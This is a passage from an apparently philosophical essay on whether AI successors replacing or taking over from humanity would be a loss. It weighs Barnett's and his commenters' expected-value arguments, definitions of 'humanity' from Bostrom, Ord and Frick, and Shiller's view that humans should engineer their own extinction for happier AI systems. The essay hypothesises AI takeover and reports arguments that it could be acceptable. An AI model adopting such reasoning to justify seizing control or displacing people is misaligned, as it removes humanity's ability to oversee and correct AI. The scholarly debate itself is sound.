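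Longtermists have a good answer to the point about selfish spending. Suppose humans devote only a tenth of their resources to creating good lives, but each unit spent this way produces a thousand times as much welfare as ordinary economic activity. That tenth then produces about 99 per cent of the total welfare. So the comparison depends on how many humans or AIs would deliberately try to do good and how well they would do it, not on how selfish the average one is. We know that some humans try to do good, and that they sometimes change their minds after hearing arguments. We know much less about what an AI that had seized power would do. As Barnett could point out, we also know very little about humans in a million years, but that doesn't make the two cases equally uncertain.

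A commenter on Barnett's post gave a different reply that works even if the two futures look equally good today. If humans stay in control, they can study whether an AI civilization would be better and hand over to AI systems later. If unaligned systems take control, humans probably can't take it back. Suppose an AI civilization is equally likely to be worth nothing or twice as much as a human one. A takeover now then has the same expected value as permanent human control. But if humans keep control and learn what an AI civilization would be worth, even a 10 per cent chance that they would step aside for a better one raises the expected value of their future by 5 per cent.

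Barnett answers that keeping our options open is valuable only if humans would use them well, and that assuming they would favours human values from the start. Delay doesn't preserve the present generation's control either, since the next generation will replace it. He is probably right that few people would step aside, but 5 per cent of 10¹⁶ lives is still 500 trillion. He would do better to argue that the AI civilization might also learn and improve. We would have to weigh that possibility against the chance that humans would step aside, and we can only guess at both.

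### What would have to survive

The scholar may find all this irrelevant, because total welfare was never his reason for wanting humanity to last. But it is unclear whether he should mind AI systems replacing humanity. They could continue to do mathematics, and if they read *Ulysses* with understanding, he would have the readers he wanted.

Some of the best-known writers on existential risk define humanity broadly enough to include such successors. Finneron-Burns quotes Bostrom, who defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Ord, who says his use of the word should include any new kinds of moral agent we create. She also describes a future in which people have uploaded their minds to computers, with their memories and values intact. On these definitions, humanity could survive even if no human bodies remained alive.

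Frick, who argues from humanity's final value, ends his paper by asking what the survival of humanity means and doesn't give a positive answer. Unlike the generations in his example that each start from scratch, AI successors could inherit our whole written history. They might also have every capacity on his list of what makes humanity special. If these capacities are all that makes humanity valuable, its value could pass to them.

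But Frick's argument also relies on our wish to keep a particular valuable thing. A perfect copy of the Sphinx, for example, wouldn't console us for losing the original. Mogensen thinks people with this conservative attitude will naturally count successors as human only if they resemble us in mind and body. Others may care more about how the successors came by their values. They could accept very strange descendants, provided each change in values happened for good reasons. By that standard, an AI that reached its values by helping people think things through might count as our heir, but one that killed us would not, even if it kept our libraries.

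Mogensen also doubts whether humanity is something we ought to conserve. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a special tragedy if humankind ended. A conservative who values species for their own sake must also consider that we are exterminating many of them. She can't excuse this by saying that evolution will eventually produce new species, because an AI could offer the same excuse for replacing us.

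Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She draws on Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. It may not matter from the point of view of the universe who makes discoveries, but we feel a kinship with our own kind and want humans to make them. On her account, human extinction is no better if intelligent life continues without us. That seems too strong. Someone who loved her family above everything could want them to stay in their house and still prefer that, if they had to die, it went to strangers who would enjoy it rather than to nobody.

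### Replacement without killing

An AI takeover might involve billions of deaths, which every altruist has reason to oppose. To find out who objects to AI replacing humans even without those deaths, we can adapt Parfit's case in which people live for a thousand years but have no children. In the adapted case, happy AI systems succeed the last people.

The aid worker who counts only people alive now has no objection to AI systems replacing humanity, unless the prospect distresses those people. A total utilitarian should welcome the replacement if the AI systems would have better lives than our descendants. Derek Shiller, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, accepts this conclusion and argues that in such circumstances we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for the AI systems. Someone who loves humanity as a particular species with a particular history would refuse, even if the successors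 were happier than we could ever be.

In the asteroid case, the total utilitarian sees by far the greatest loss. If happy successors would take our place, however, she may see no loss at all, while the lover of humanity sees almost as much as before. People whose views depend less on welfare alone may therefore oppose replacement more firmly, but there are exceptions. The scholar could be satisfied with AI mathematicians, and a total utilitarian who expected the successors to be unconscious or miserable would oppose them as firmly as anyone.

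Barnett calls the wish to keep our own species going "human species preservationism". He points out that it could justify delaying a cure for ageing by a hundred years, at the cost of billions of early deaths, to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. He rejects it partly because it is speciesist, meaning that it favours a group merely for its species. If happy AI systems already existed, it would be hard to defend letting them die so that humans could have more room. But we can't wrong successors we never create, and people who want grandchildren instead of replacements don't seem guilty of prejudice. The deaths from ageing are a more serious objection, because they would happen to people who exist.

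In the comments on *Why I am not a successionist*, someone proposed a compromise between two characters. Mundane Mandy wants her friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies. Galaxy-brain Gavin is impartial and doesn't care whether minds run on brains or computers. Mandy would get everything within a billion light years, and Gavin would get the rest, out to 45 billion. Mandy's share would be about one part in 90,000 of the available universe by volume, which is still far more than she could use. Another commenter objected that Mandy doesn't want to risk everything she cares about for a small chance of Gavin's utopia. She could happily accept his offer of distant galaxies if she were sure the AI systems he sent there would leave the Earth alone.
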